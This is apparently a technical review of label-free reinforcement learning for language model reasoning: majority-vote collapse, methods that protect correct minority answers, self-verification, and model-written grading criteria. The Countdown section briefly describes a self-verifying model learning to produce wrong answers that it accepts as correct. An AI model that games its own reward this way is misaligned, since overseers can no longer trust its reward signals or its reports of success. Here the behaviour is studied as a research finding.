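He and colleagues also compared test-time training with training on a large set. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps, with 40 questions per step, on either the 40 problems of AMC 2023 or the full DAPO set. Training on AMC raised accuracy on AMC and on AIME 2024, and the gains held. Training on DAPO produced the usual rise and fall. The AMC run repeated the same 40 questions at every step, while the DAPO run made only about 1.4 passes through its problems.

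When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its repeated samples ended up agreeing on one answer for nearly every question, as they had after the collapse. But accuracy stayed high, so the answers must still have differed between questions. Gains soon levelled off, and test-time training improved only modestly on the base model's 32-sample vote, though the improvement was greater on larger test sets.

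An appendix by He and colleagues reports a bigger advantage for the trained models over the initial vote. With 1,024 samples per question, the base models' majority vote scored 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After TTRL, single attempts scored 48.9% and 68.1%. The appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match the original TTRL results on AMC. The initial vote had nearly stopped changing after 32 samples, so a shortage of votes cannot explain the advantage. He and colleagues conclude that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems, but gains on questions like problem B could produce the same result.

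Small sets do not rule out collapse, however: it ended three of the 30 TTRL runs by Wang and colleagues.

### Using collapse to compare base models

The timing of the collapse depends on the base model, so He and colleagues use it to measure how much a model could gain from reinforcement learning. They define the *Model Collapse Step* as the training step at which reward accuracy under majority voting falls below 1%, which can happen only when nearly every attempt matches a wrong majority answer.

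For seven base models, the researchers compared this step with the gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of training on DAPO with true answers. They also calculated the difference between each model's pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

| Base model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from true answers (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
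| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

The models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with true answers, apart from one tie. The gap between pass@256 and pass@1 was a less accurate way to rank the models by these gains. One likely reason collapse time matches the gains is that both kinds of training depend on how often the base model samples correct solutions.

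With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the test needed 1.19 billion generated tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers. The measure as He and colleagues define it requires an answer key, because reward accuracy compares the vote's rewards with the true ones, although they say the test needs no true answers.

Seven models are also a small sample. Five are Qwen models, which may have been trained on the AIME 2024 problems, and the two from other families are at the bottom of both rankings. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect a difference between the Qwen models and the other two.

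Other runs in the same paper do not fully match the table. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable longer than Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reverse of their order in the table. In another, Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and He and colleagues concluded that smaller models are more stable. Yet Qwen3-8B-Base lasted longest of all the models in the table, so the effect of model size is unclear.

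Earlier training on worked solutions had a more consistent effect. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned long reasoning from a stronger model's solutions, but fell close to zero by about step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A Llama model with similar fine-tuning also collapsed, but later than its base version.

### Weak base models

Label-free training harms some models without first producing a lasting gain. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested several label-free methods on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on how well a model could already reason, and weaker models often ended up below their starting accuracy. The smaller models did not write reasoning that was long or varied enough to learn from. The difficulty of the training questions also had a large effect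 on the results.

The proposed remedy starts with easier questions and leaves out those where no answer gets a majority. It improved models of every size tested. This fits the results on the easy third of DAPO, because both methods avoid questions where a model's votes are least reliable.

However, a low starting score does not always mean weak reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.2% on GSM8K before INTUITOR training because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Afterwards it scored 71.1%, close to the 74.7% it reached when trained with true answers. It could already do much of the mathematics and mainly had to learn to respond properly. By contrast, even training with true answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's AIME 2024 score by only one point in He and colleagues' tests.

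## Changes to the vote that protect correct minority answers

On problem B of the three-problem test, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer with probability 0.35, so majority voting usually penalises the correct answer and rewards the wrong one. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect correct minority answers without using the true answers.

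Vote counts alone are not enough to determine when to overturn the most common answer. Suppose a model attempts each of two questions 64 times, and on both questions the top answer gets 22 votes, the runner-up gets 13, and the rest are scattered. The top answer is correct on one question and the runner-up is correct on the other. A rule that uses only the counts treats both questions the same, so it gets at most one of them right.

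A rule can outperform the vote only if right answers differ from wrong ones in some regular way besides how often they appear. For example, the model might be more confident in its correct attempts, or those attempts might resemble one another more or give the same answer when the question is reworded.

### Soft rewards for minority answers

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward minority answers as well as the majority. Their method, DARE, counts the n attempts that give each answer and measures the answer's uncertainty u, which is the average entropy of the token probabilities in those attempts. The basic reward for an answer is

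p = (n / u) / sum of (n / u) over all answers

DARE adds a bonus of α · (1 − n/M) · (1 − u) for rare answers with low uncertainty, where M is the number of attempts and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. It also drops answers whose p is below a threshold and recalculates the rewards for the rest.

Suppose that, of 20 attempts at problem B, 7 give the leading wrong answer, 4 give the correct one and 9 each give an answer that no other attempt gives. Under majority voting, GRPO assigns each correct attempt an advantage of −0.73. If the reward is instead the fraction of attempts that give the same answer, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.11, so training no longer makes the correct answer less likely. But each attempt with the leading wrong answer has an advantage of +1.24, so that answer's probability still rises faster.

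The bonus cannot reverse this order unless the answers differ in uncertainty. If every answer has the same u, between 0 and 1, an answer with a share s of the attempts earns

s · (1 − α(1 − u)) + α(1 − u)

which still rises with s. DARE can therefore put a correct minority ahead only if its attempts are more certain than those of the wrong majority.

Entropy measurements in *What If Consensus Lies?* give this assumption some support. For Qwen2.5-3B, average entropy was 0.208 for correct attempts and 0.288 for incorrect ones on AIME 2024, and 0.245 and 0.272 on MATH-500. The ratio of incorrect to correct entropy was therefore about 1.4 and 1.1, but the correct answer on problem B would need a ratio of 1.75 to win without the bonus. The averages also combine easy and hard questions, and correct attempts come disproportionately from easy ones, where entropy may be lower for all attempts. They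 therefore do not show that a correct minority has lower entropy than a wrong majority on the same question.

The soft reward alone, without the bonus or the threshold, scored only 0.7 to 0.9 points above TTRL on AIME 2024 and AMC.

### Rewarding varied reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority answer as the label but give extra reward to unusual reasoning. In their method, EVOL-RL, a separate embedding model turns the reasoning in each attempt into a vector, so that a program can measure how similar two attempts are. Let s be an attempt's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and m its highest similarity to any other attempt. Then

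novelty = 1 − (s + m) / 2

The program rescales novelty to a range of 0 to 1, separately for majority and minority attempts. An attempt with rescaled novelty v receives a reward of 0.5 + 0.5v if it gives the majority answer and −1 + 0.5v if it gives a different answer. An attempt without a readable numerical answer receives −1.

Every majority attempt earns at least 0.5 and every minority attempt at most −0.5, so this reward can help the correct answer to problem B only indirectly. When all the attempts at a question agree, TTRL stops learning from it, but EVOL-RL continues to favour less common ways of reaching the answer. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the cap on increases in a token's probability. If the extra variety includes better methods, they can spread to other questions through the shared weights and change later votes.

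Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems without their answers. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
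| GPQA-Diamond | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 37.2 / 88.7 |

The comparison of EVOL-RL with TTRL used two Qwen3 models, each trained on three question sets and scored on five benchmarks. EVOL-RL raised pass@16 above the base model's in 29 of the 30 cases, while TTRL lowered it in 24. After the 4B model trained with TTRL on AIME 2024, its pass@1 and pass@16 on that benchmark were both 16.7%, because it solved the same five of the 30 problems on every attempt and none of the others.

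This is good evidence that label-free training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence that the training adds new abilities, because 16 attempts often miss answers the base model can already produce.

The accuracy of the majority answer over 16 attempts levelled off early under TTRL but began a second rise under EVOL-RL, so the added variety seems to have corrected some wrong votes. For the 4B model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. The three additions also raised pass@16 on the AIME benchmarks by 7 to 12 points when training used true answers, which suggests that they help by encouraging exploration in general.

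EVOL-RL relies on the idea that varied reasoning is more likely to include a correct method. Zhou and colleagues prove that its objective preserves several correct solutions, but the proof assumes that the reward identifies correct answers. When the majority answer is wrong, the same objective would preserve several ways of reaching it.

### Withholding or weakening updates

A more cautious approach is to learn less from doubtful votes. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, called SCRL, accepts the leading answer as a label only if it has at least 37.5% of the attempts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Problem A passes, with shares of 40% and 25%, but problem B fails. SCRL also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the attempts and at least average entropy. The correct answer to problem B is common enough to avoid this penalty.

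This protection may not last long. As the rare answers lose probability, the two leading answers gain it. If those two keep the same ratio, the wrong one reaches 37.5% once the combined share of the other answers falls from 45% to 41%, and SCRL then accepts it as the label. To prevent this, something has to strengthen the correct answer first. The reward does include a small term that favours low entropy, so SCRL relies on much the same regularity as DARE.

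SCRL reduced the drop in pass@16 but did not reliably raise it above the base model's. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on AIME 2025 with SCRL, its pass@16 on AMC was 60.2%, compared with 54.2% under TTRL and 67.5% before training. Its pass@16 on MATH-500 rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.0%.

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues designed for the extinction window, tracks how often each question's majority answer has changed in recent steps. It intervenes in three ways:

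1. It gives a question less weight while its majority answer keeps changing, so the model commits more slowly.
2. During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. Once a contested question has settled on one answer, it randomly skips some of that question's updates.

Lin and colleagues describe the first intervention as scaling the rewards. GRPO would cancel this scaling because it divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. Their full objective also applies the weight to the question's loss, where it has an effect.

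The second intervention would often miss problem B, because a quarter of 64 votes is 16 and the correct answer gets about 13 on average. It reaches 16 in only about one round of voting in five.

TTRL-Guard assumes that correct answers are still competing while the votes are unstable. The earlier measurements on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct support this, but instability does not show which answer is correct. The interventions can also slow a correct answer that is overtaking a wrong one.

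For that model, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% under TTRL to 28.0%, although the same paper elsewhere gives TTRL's figure on MATH-500 as 53.8%. The share of newly learned problems stayed below 1%, so the method mainly limited damage. Lin and colleagues recommend it for models that start with about 30% to 70% of attempts correct. They warn that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. This tuning is difficult without labels.

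The method that Wang and colleagues designed against sampling variation, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of attempts, one with the chosen answer and one without, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Let q be the probability, according to the current model, that the first attempt is the better one. Within each question, the method weights pairs in proportion to

q^(1/β)

where β is proportional to the majority's share of the votes. The size of the push from each pair is proportional to 1 − q. If two pairs have q = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the weighted average of 1 − q is 0.33 with β = 1 but 0.22 with β = 0.25. A narrow majority therefore leads to a smaller update.

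The method also stores a question's attempts the first time they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote gives a different answer. Removing this step lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH-500 score from 58.4% to 56.3%. But the stored answer may be wrong, in which case this step would train the model on a mistake again.

Of these methods, PC-Dr.DPO relies on the weakest assumption, that a narrow majority is more likely than a wide one to change if the model samples again. This follows from the statistics of sampling. The method does not protect against a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

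### Comparing the reasoning behind each answer

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, look for a group of attempts that agree in their reasoning as well as their answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Link every pair of attempts that give the same answer. The link is stronger if their texts share more four-character strings and if the model was more confident in both, as measured by average log-probability per token.
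2. Give all 64 attempts equal weight, then repeatedly move weight towards attempts with stronger links, until it settles on one group.
3. Use that group's answer as the label, and reward each attempt according to how strongly it is linked to the group.

Because all attempts start with equal weight, a larger group starts with an advantage. Ignoring confidence, a correct group of n attempts defeats a wrong group of m only if

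average link in the correct group / average link in the wrong group > (m − 1) / (n − 1)

For 8 correct attempts against 24 wrong ones, the ratio of link strengths must exceed 3.3. Similar reasoning alone cannot produce this ratio, because with the paper's settings, link strengths before the adjustment for confidence range from 0.55 to 1, so their ratio is at most 1.8.

Confidence has to make up the difference. Mehrish and Vascon report a confidence gap that multiplies the threshold by about 0.29, lowering it from 3.3 to 0.95. The correct group then wins even if its reasoning is no more coherent than the wrong group's. But a simple vote with the same confidence weights would also choose the correct group, because its 8 attempts would count for as much as 27 or 28 wrong ones.

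CoRE therefore depends heavily on the model being more confident in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. If we treat the entropy differences for Qwen2.5-3B as rough confidence gaps, they would lower the threshold by only 10% to 27%. In the gradient experiments by Wilson and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence produced about three times as many wrong rewards as plain majority voting.

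Mehrish and Vascon tested each part of the method on seven models and six question sets, with three runs per combination. When their results are averaged, TTRL improves on the untrained models by 20.4 points, the text links alone by 19.5, confidence alone by 20.5, and both together by 21.7. More directly, CoRE's labels were more accurate than majority labels for two Qwen2.5-Math models before any training.

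CoRE scored higher than TTRL with all seven models when they trained only on level-4 MATH-500 problems, the second-hardest level, but with only one when they trained on all of MATH-500.

### Voting across rewritten questions

A wrong answer that depends on the wording of a question may lose its lead when the wording changes. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rewrite its own test questions. The model first answers the original question by majority vote. If the winning answer has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the attempts, the model receives the question and that answer, and writes new versions of the question that should have the same answer.

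Training then uses the rewritten questions in two ways. One treats each version as a separate question with its own vote. The other takes an equal number of attempts from every version and holds a single vote across all of them.

Suppose the original wording of problem B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong one 0.35, but three rewordings each give them 0.40 and 0.25. In the combined vote, the correct answer leads by 0.35 to 0.275. If the model makes the same mistake whatever the wording, the wrong answer still wins.

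The rewriting step can also introduce errors. If the majority answer is wrong, the model is prompted to write new questions that have this answer, and it may change the problem to fit. The filters check the length of each new question and the level of agreement on the original, but not whether the meaning has stayed the same.

Results for Qwen3-4B suggest that agreement across wordings is not the main source of the gain:

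| Training method | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 85.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Combined vote only | 86.4 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| Separate votes only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 46.6 |
| Both | 90.3 | 71.1 | 48.0 |

The combined vote added about one point to TTRL, while training on each version separately added 3.4 to 8.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more varied questions. The improvement also depended on the filter. When Bai and colleagues changed its lower limit on agreement from 12.5% to 0 or 25%, the MATH-500 score fell from 90.3% to about 86%, close to TTRL's 85.0%.

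### Size of the gains over TTRL

The table compares average pass@1 for representative models. The DARE and PC-Dr.DPO averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because the DARE paper's printed averages are about two points too high and the PC-Dr.DPO paper gives none.

| Method | Model | Benchmarks | TTRL | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | 39.6 | 42.2 |
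| DARE | Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| TTRL-Guard | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 6 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| TTVS | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
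| TTVS | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 35.0 | 36.4 |

Most of the gains are between one and five points. Of these papers, only the one on SCRL reports pass@k, so the other methods' higher scores could come entirely from answers that the base model already produced.

A single benchmark sometimes accounts for much of a method's average gain. About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, equivalent to between two and three more problems out of 30. Most of SCRL's gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which TTRL peaked at 10.8% before its accuracy fell, while SCRL reached 43.1%. Without Minerva, SCRL's average gain is 1.9 points. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored four points below TTRL on Minerva, probably because different ways of writing the same answer split the vote and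 left too few accepted labels.

PC-Dr.DPO also helped most where TTRL had failed. TTRL had reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro to about the level of guessing, while training with PC-Dr.DPO instead raised it to 45.3%, almost six points above the untrained model. On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO beat TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points across the five models tested. Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 settings, but in two of those settings every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO.

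## How close self-verification comes to true labels

A model might also correct a wrong vote by judging whether each attempt is correct, which researchers call *self-verification*. The same model writes solutions under one prompt and checks them under another. This could work on problem B if the model can recognise a mistake it often makes.

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Making 46 from the numbers 3, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but confirming that 25 + 3 × 7 = 46 takes only one calculation. Whether a language model benefits from this depends on how well it can check answers.

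### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgements could improve its output before any training. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of solutions from model f, and f[g] the solutions that remain after model g has filtered them. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, this is the gain from self-verification if training reproduces the filtered solutions perfectly.

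The gap depends on two error rates. Suppose a share p of the attempts at a question are correct, and the judge accepts correct attempts with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Among the accepted attempts, the odds of being correct are

(a / b) · p / (1 − p)

so the gap is positive only if a is greater than b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, filtering raises the correct answer to problem B from 20% of the attempts to 50%, and lowers the leading wrong answer from 35% to 22%. The correct answer moves ahead whenever the judge accepts it more than 1.75 times as readily as the leading wrong one. On problem C, the judge has no correct attempt to accept.

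Song and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They tried several ways of judging the solutions, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament. On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before judging. The smallest models mostly had none, although Qwen2-0.5B had a gap of 3.4 points in one comparison. When models scored solutions after reasoning, the *relative gap*, which divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

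Trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 4×4 sudoku puzzles gave different results. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The gap on trivia was close to zero at every model size, because a model that does not know a fact usually cannot check it either. On sudoku, only models with about 70 billion parameters benefited, even though sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that pre-training data probably contains far more checking of mathematics than of sudoku.

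### Training on Knights and Knaves

A positive gap shows that a model's judgements contain a useful signal, but not how much of the benefit of true labels that signal can provide. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, tested this on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out which from what they say. For example, if A says that B is a knave and B says that both are knights, A must be a knight and B a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers.

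The researchers trained instruction-tuned models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. One round of training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model judged each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the judgements called it correct, and as wrong if at least 60% called it wrong. With 16 judgements, this discards solutions that get seven to nine votes of "correct".
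4. The researchers paired accepted solutions with rejected ones and trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

DPO makes the accepted solution more likely relative to the rejected one. If Δ is the change in a solution's log-probability since the start of the round and σ is the logistic function, the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β · (Δ_accepted − Δ_rejected) )

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on pairs labelled with the true answers. The table shows accuracy for Google's Gemma 3 4B by the number of people in the test puzzles. In the curriculum, the model trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

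| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Self-judged curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One round with true labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
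| Curriculum with true labels | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between self-judged training and training on true labels, but the larger figure compares one self-judged round with a two-stage curriculum that used true labels. When both methods follow the same schedule, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 points after the curriculum. In both cases, the gain from self-judging was about 62% as large as the gain from true labels.

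That share is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried four acceptance thresholds, from 50% to 80%, and the table shows only the best self-judged results. The curriculum's accuracy ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on the threshold in its second stage, and someone without labels would not know which threshold to choose.

The model's own judgements were an adequate substitute for true labels on the easy puzzles in the first stage, but not on the harder ones in the second. When it judged its own solutions to the easy puzzles and used true labels only on the harder ones, it also reached 53.3%. When it used true labels on the easy puzzles and its own judgements on the harder ones, it reached 48.0% at best, little more than the 46.6% it had after the first stage.

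### The hardest puzzles

Training only on puzzles with two or three people raised accuracy on puzzles with six to eight from 10.3% to 17.5%, so the model learned something that carried over to larger puzzles. But when training relied only on self-judging, accuracy on the larger puzzles never exceeded about 21%, while two-round runs that used true labels in the second round reached 28% to 30%.

Qi and colleagues compared pass@1 with pass@32 to find out whether the model had learned to solve new puzzles. Over three self-judged rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. They interpret this as sharpening.

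Pass@32 is a poor test on these puzzles, however, because they have so few possible answers. A puzzle with four people has only 16, so 32 blind guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Averaged over all the puzzle sizes, blind guessing would score about 60%. Answers to MATH-500 are harder to guess correctly, and pass@1 there similarly rose from 75.8% to 78.3% while pass@32 stayed at about 94%. A score that high leaves little room for improvement, so the results are consistent with sharpening but would not reveal a small number of newly solvable problems.

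### Why model strength matters

The benefit of self-judging varied widely between models. The next table shows accuracy on all puzzle sizes after one round of training.

| Model | Untrained | Self-judged | Self-judged, with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

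In the version with revision, the model criticises a solution in words and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. When a rewrite turns a rejected solution into an accepted one, the two form a training pair. The 12B model trained this way scored within a point of training with true labels, and a point is about the size of the random variation between test runs. It made 87% of the gain that true labels gave, and on the largest puzzles it scored 27.5%, against 27.0% with true labels.

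This is the study's best result for self-verification, but it is compared with a single round of training on true labels, without revision. The 4B model gained almost seven more points when a true-label round followed a self-judged one, and the 12B model might also have improved with more training on true labels.

The 1B model hardly changed. Its 8.4% is the best result from four thresholds, and the other three left it below its starting accuracy. The Qwen model is larger, but it started at 17.3% and gained only about a sixth as much from self-judging as from true labels. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% on these puzzles before its judgements do more good than harm. All four models fit that suggestion, but four are too few to show where the cutoff is.

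Judging errors help explain the difference. The researchers had the 4B and 1B Gemma models each judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 4B model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the incorrect ones, an a/b ratio of only 1.24. The 1B model accepted 16 and 15, a ratio of 1.07, so its judgments were almost useless for filtering. It also rejected about two thirds of the correct solutions, leaving few good examples to train on.

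Judging each solution many times removes random errors but not consistent ones. In a separate check with 60 questions, taking the majority of three judgements instead of one changed the 4B model's accuracy on these puzzles by less than two points. Most of its errors therefore seem to be consistent, like a wrong answer that wins the vote however many attempts the model makes.

Revision has similar risks. In 100 examples, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model corrected and spoiled similar numbers of solutions, so revision helped it little.

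### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

Qi and colleagues also trained models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning questions that includes proofs and other problems whose answers a program cannot check.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
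| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

The largest gain was 2.9 points. Doubling the training pairs to 40,000 brought little further improvement, and Gemma's scores on TabMWP and Knights and Knaves fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones on open-ended questions. They could not test this directly because, without true labels, they could not separate judging errors from the effect of training on different kinds of question.

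Poor judgement may not be the whole explanation. Gemma 3 4B gained far more from training on Knights and Knaves puzzles than on MATH problems, even though it judged only 53% to 60% of puzzle solutions correctly, compared with 81% to 89% of MATH solutions. But it already solved about three quarters of MATH-500, so a judge that accepted every solution would be right about that often. The training and test questions also matched much more closely in the puzzle experiment.

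### Countdown

He et al. tested self-verification in continuous reinforcement learning on Countdown, the task from the opening example of combining numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems and tested them on another 1,000. In one run, the model judged its own expressions, and its verdict was the reward. The other runs used either the trajectory-level entropy reward, which favours confident responses, or a program that checked each expression exactly.

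Both models reached much higher accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong expressions that it would accept. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. But under majority voting on large question sets, reward accuracy did not recover after it collapsed.

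He and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was really learning to solve the problems and that self-verification resists exploitation. The rise in correct solutions supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because reward accuracy can recover even if the model gets no better at judging solutions. For example, if a model accepted every solution, its reward accuracy would equal the share of correct solutions and would rise as the solutions improved. The runs also lasted only 500 to 600 steps, whereas the most stable runs with intrinsic rewards took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

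They class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving, not on the model's confidence. But the model does the checking, so only the questions come from outside, which makes this a closed loop as defined here. They argue that external checks stay equally reliable as a model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates expressions, but a model checking its own work can misread an expression or learn to write ones it misjudges. They also found that the result depended on how well a model followed the checking instructions. Instruction-tuned models started higher and were less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

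### Climbing to harder tasks without labels

The puzzle curriculum had only two stages and never included training on puzzles with six to eight people. A longer curriculum might go further, because at each stage the model only has to produce and recognise enough correct answers to problems slightly harder than those it has already learned.

Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time and eleven-digit numbers 60% of the time. The majority answer to most eleven-digit problems will be correct, so the model can train on those majority answers until it is reliable at eleven digits, and then move on to twelve. Because it advances one digit at a time, its initial accuracy on 100-digit numbers doesn't matter.

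*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* reports that a model progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition by training on its own answers. The same approach worked for copying strings and finding paths through mazes. The researchers filtered the answers by length and by majority vote to keep errors from building up.

The addition result is closer to solving problem C than anything majority voting achieved on the mathematics benchmarks. A model that has only learned to add ten-digit numbers would almost never produce a correct 100-digit sum, however many samples it drew. But addition follows the same rule at every length, so each stage of the curriculum requires only a small extension of what the model already does. Competition problems do not form such a sequence, and a harder one may need an idea that no easier one needs. The curriculum also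 adds information, because someone has to order the tasks by difficulty.

### Grading criteria written by the model

Medical advice and research summaries have no single final answer to vote on, since two good responses may differ in wording and detail. Responses can also agree while leaving out the same warning. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a list of criteria that the model writes for each question, such as whether a response mentions when to see a doctor.

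Three copies of the same model take part. One writes the criteria, one judges responses against them, and one learns to answer. Only the last changes during training. For each criterion, the judge reasons about the response and then gives a verdict, and the score is the probability of a positive verdict:

score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

Probabilities preserve small differences between responses. Yes-or-no answers would often give several responses the same total, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

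The criteria change as the answers improve. After each set of responses, the program stores a good, a middling and a bad one, chosen so that their total scores are far apart. The criteria writer sees these examples and proposes new criteria that might explain the differences. Each criterion then receives a weight based on

4 · (variance of its scores) · (agreement with the order good, middling, bad)

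A criterion that scores three such responses at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.43. A criterion that gives all three the same score or ranks them in reverse gets zero. Criteria that stay near the bottom for three rounds in a row are dropped.

This procedure is partly circular, because the existing criteria determine which responses count as good. It keeps a new criterion if that criterion agrees with the others, and would therefore remove a sound one that contradicts them, much as majority voting penalises a correct minority answer.

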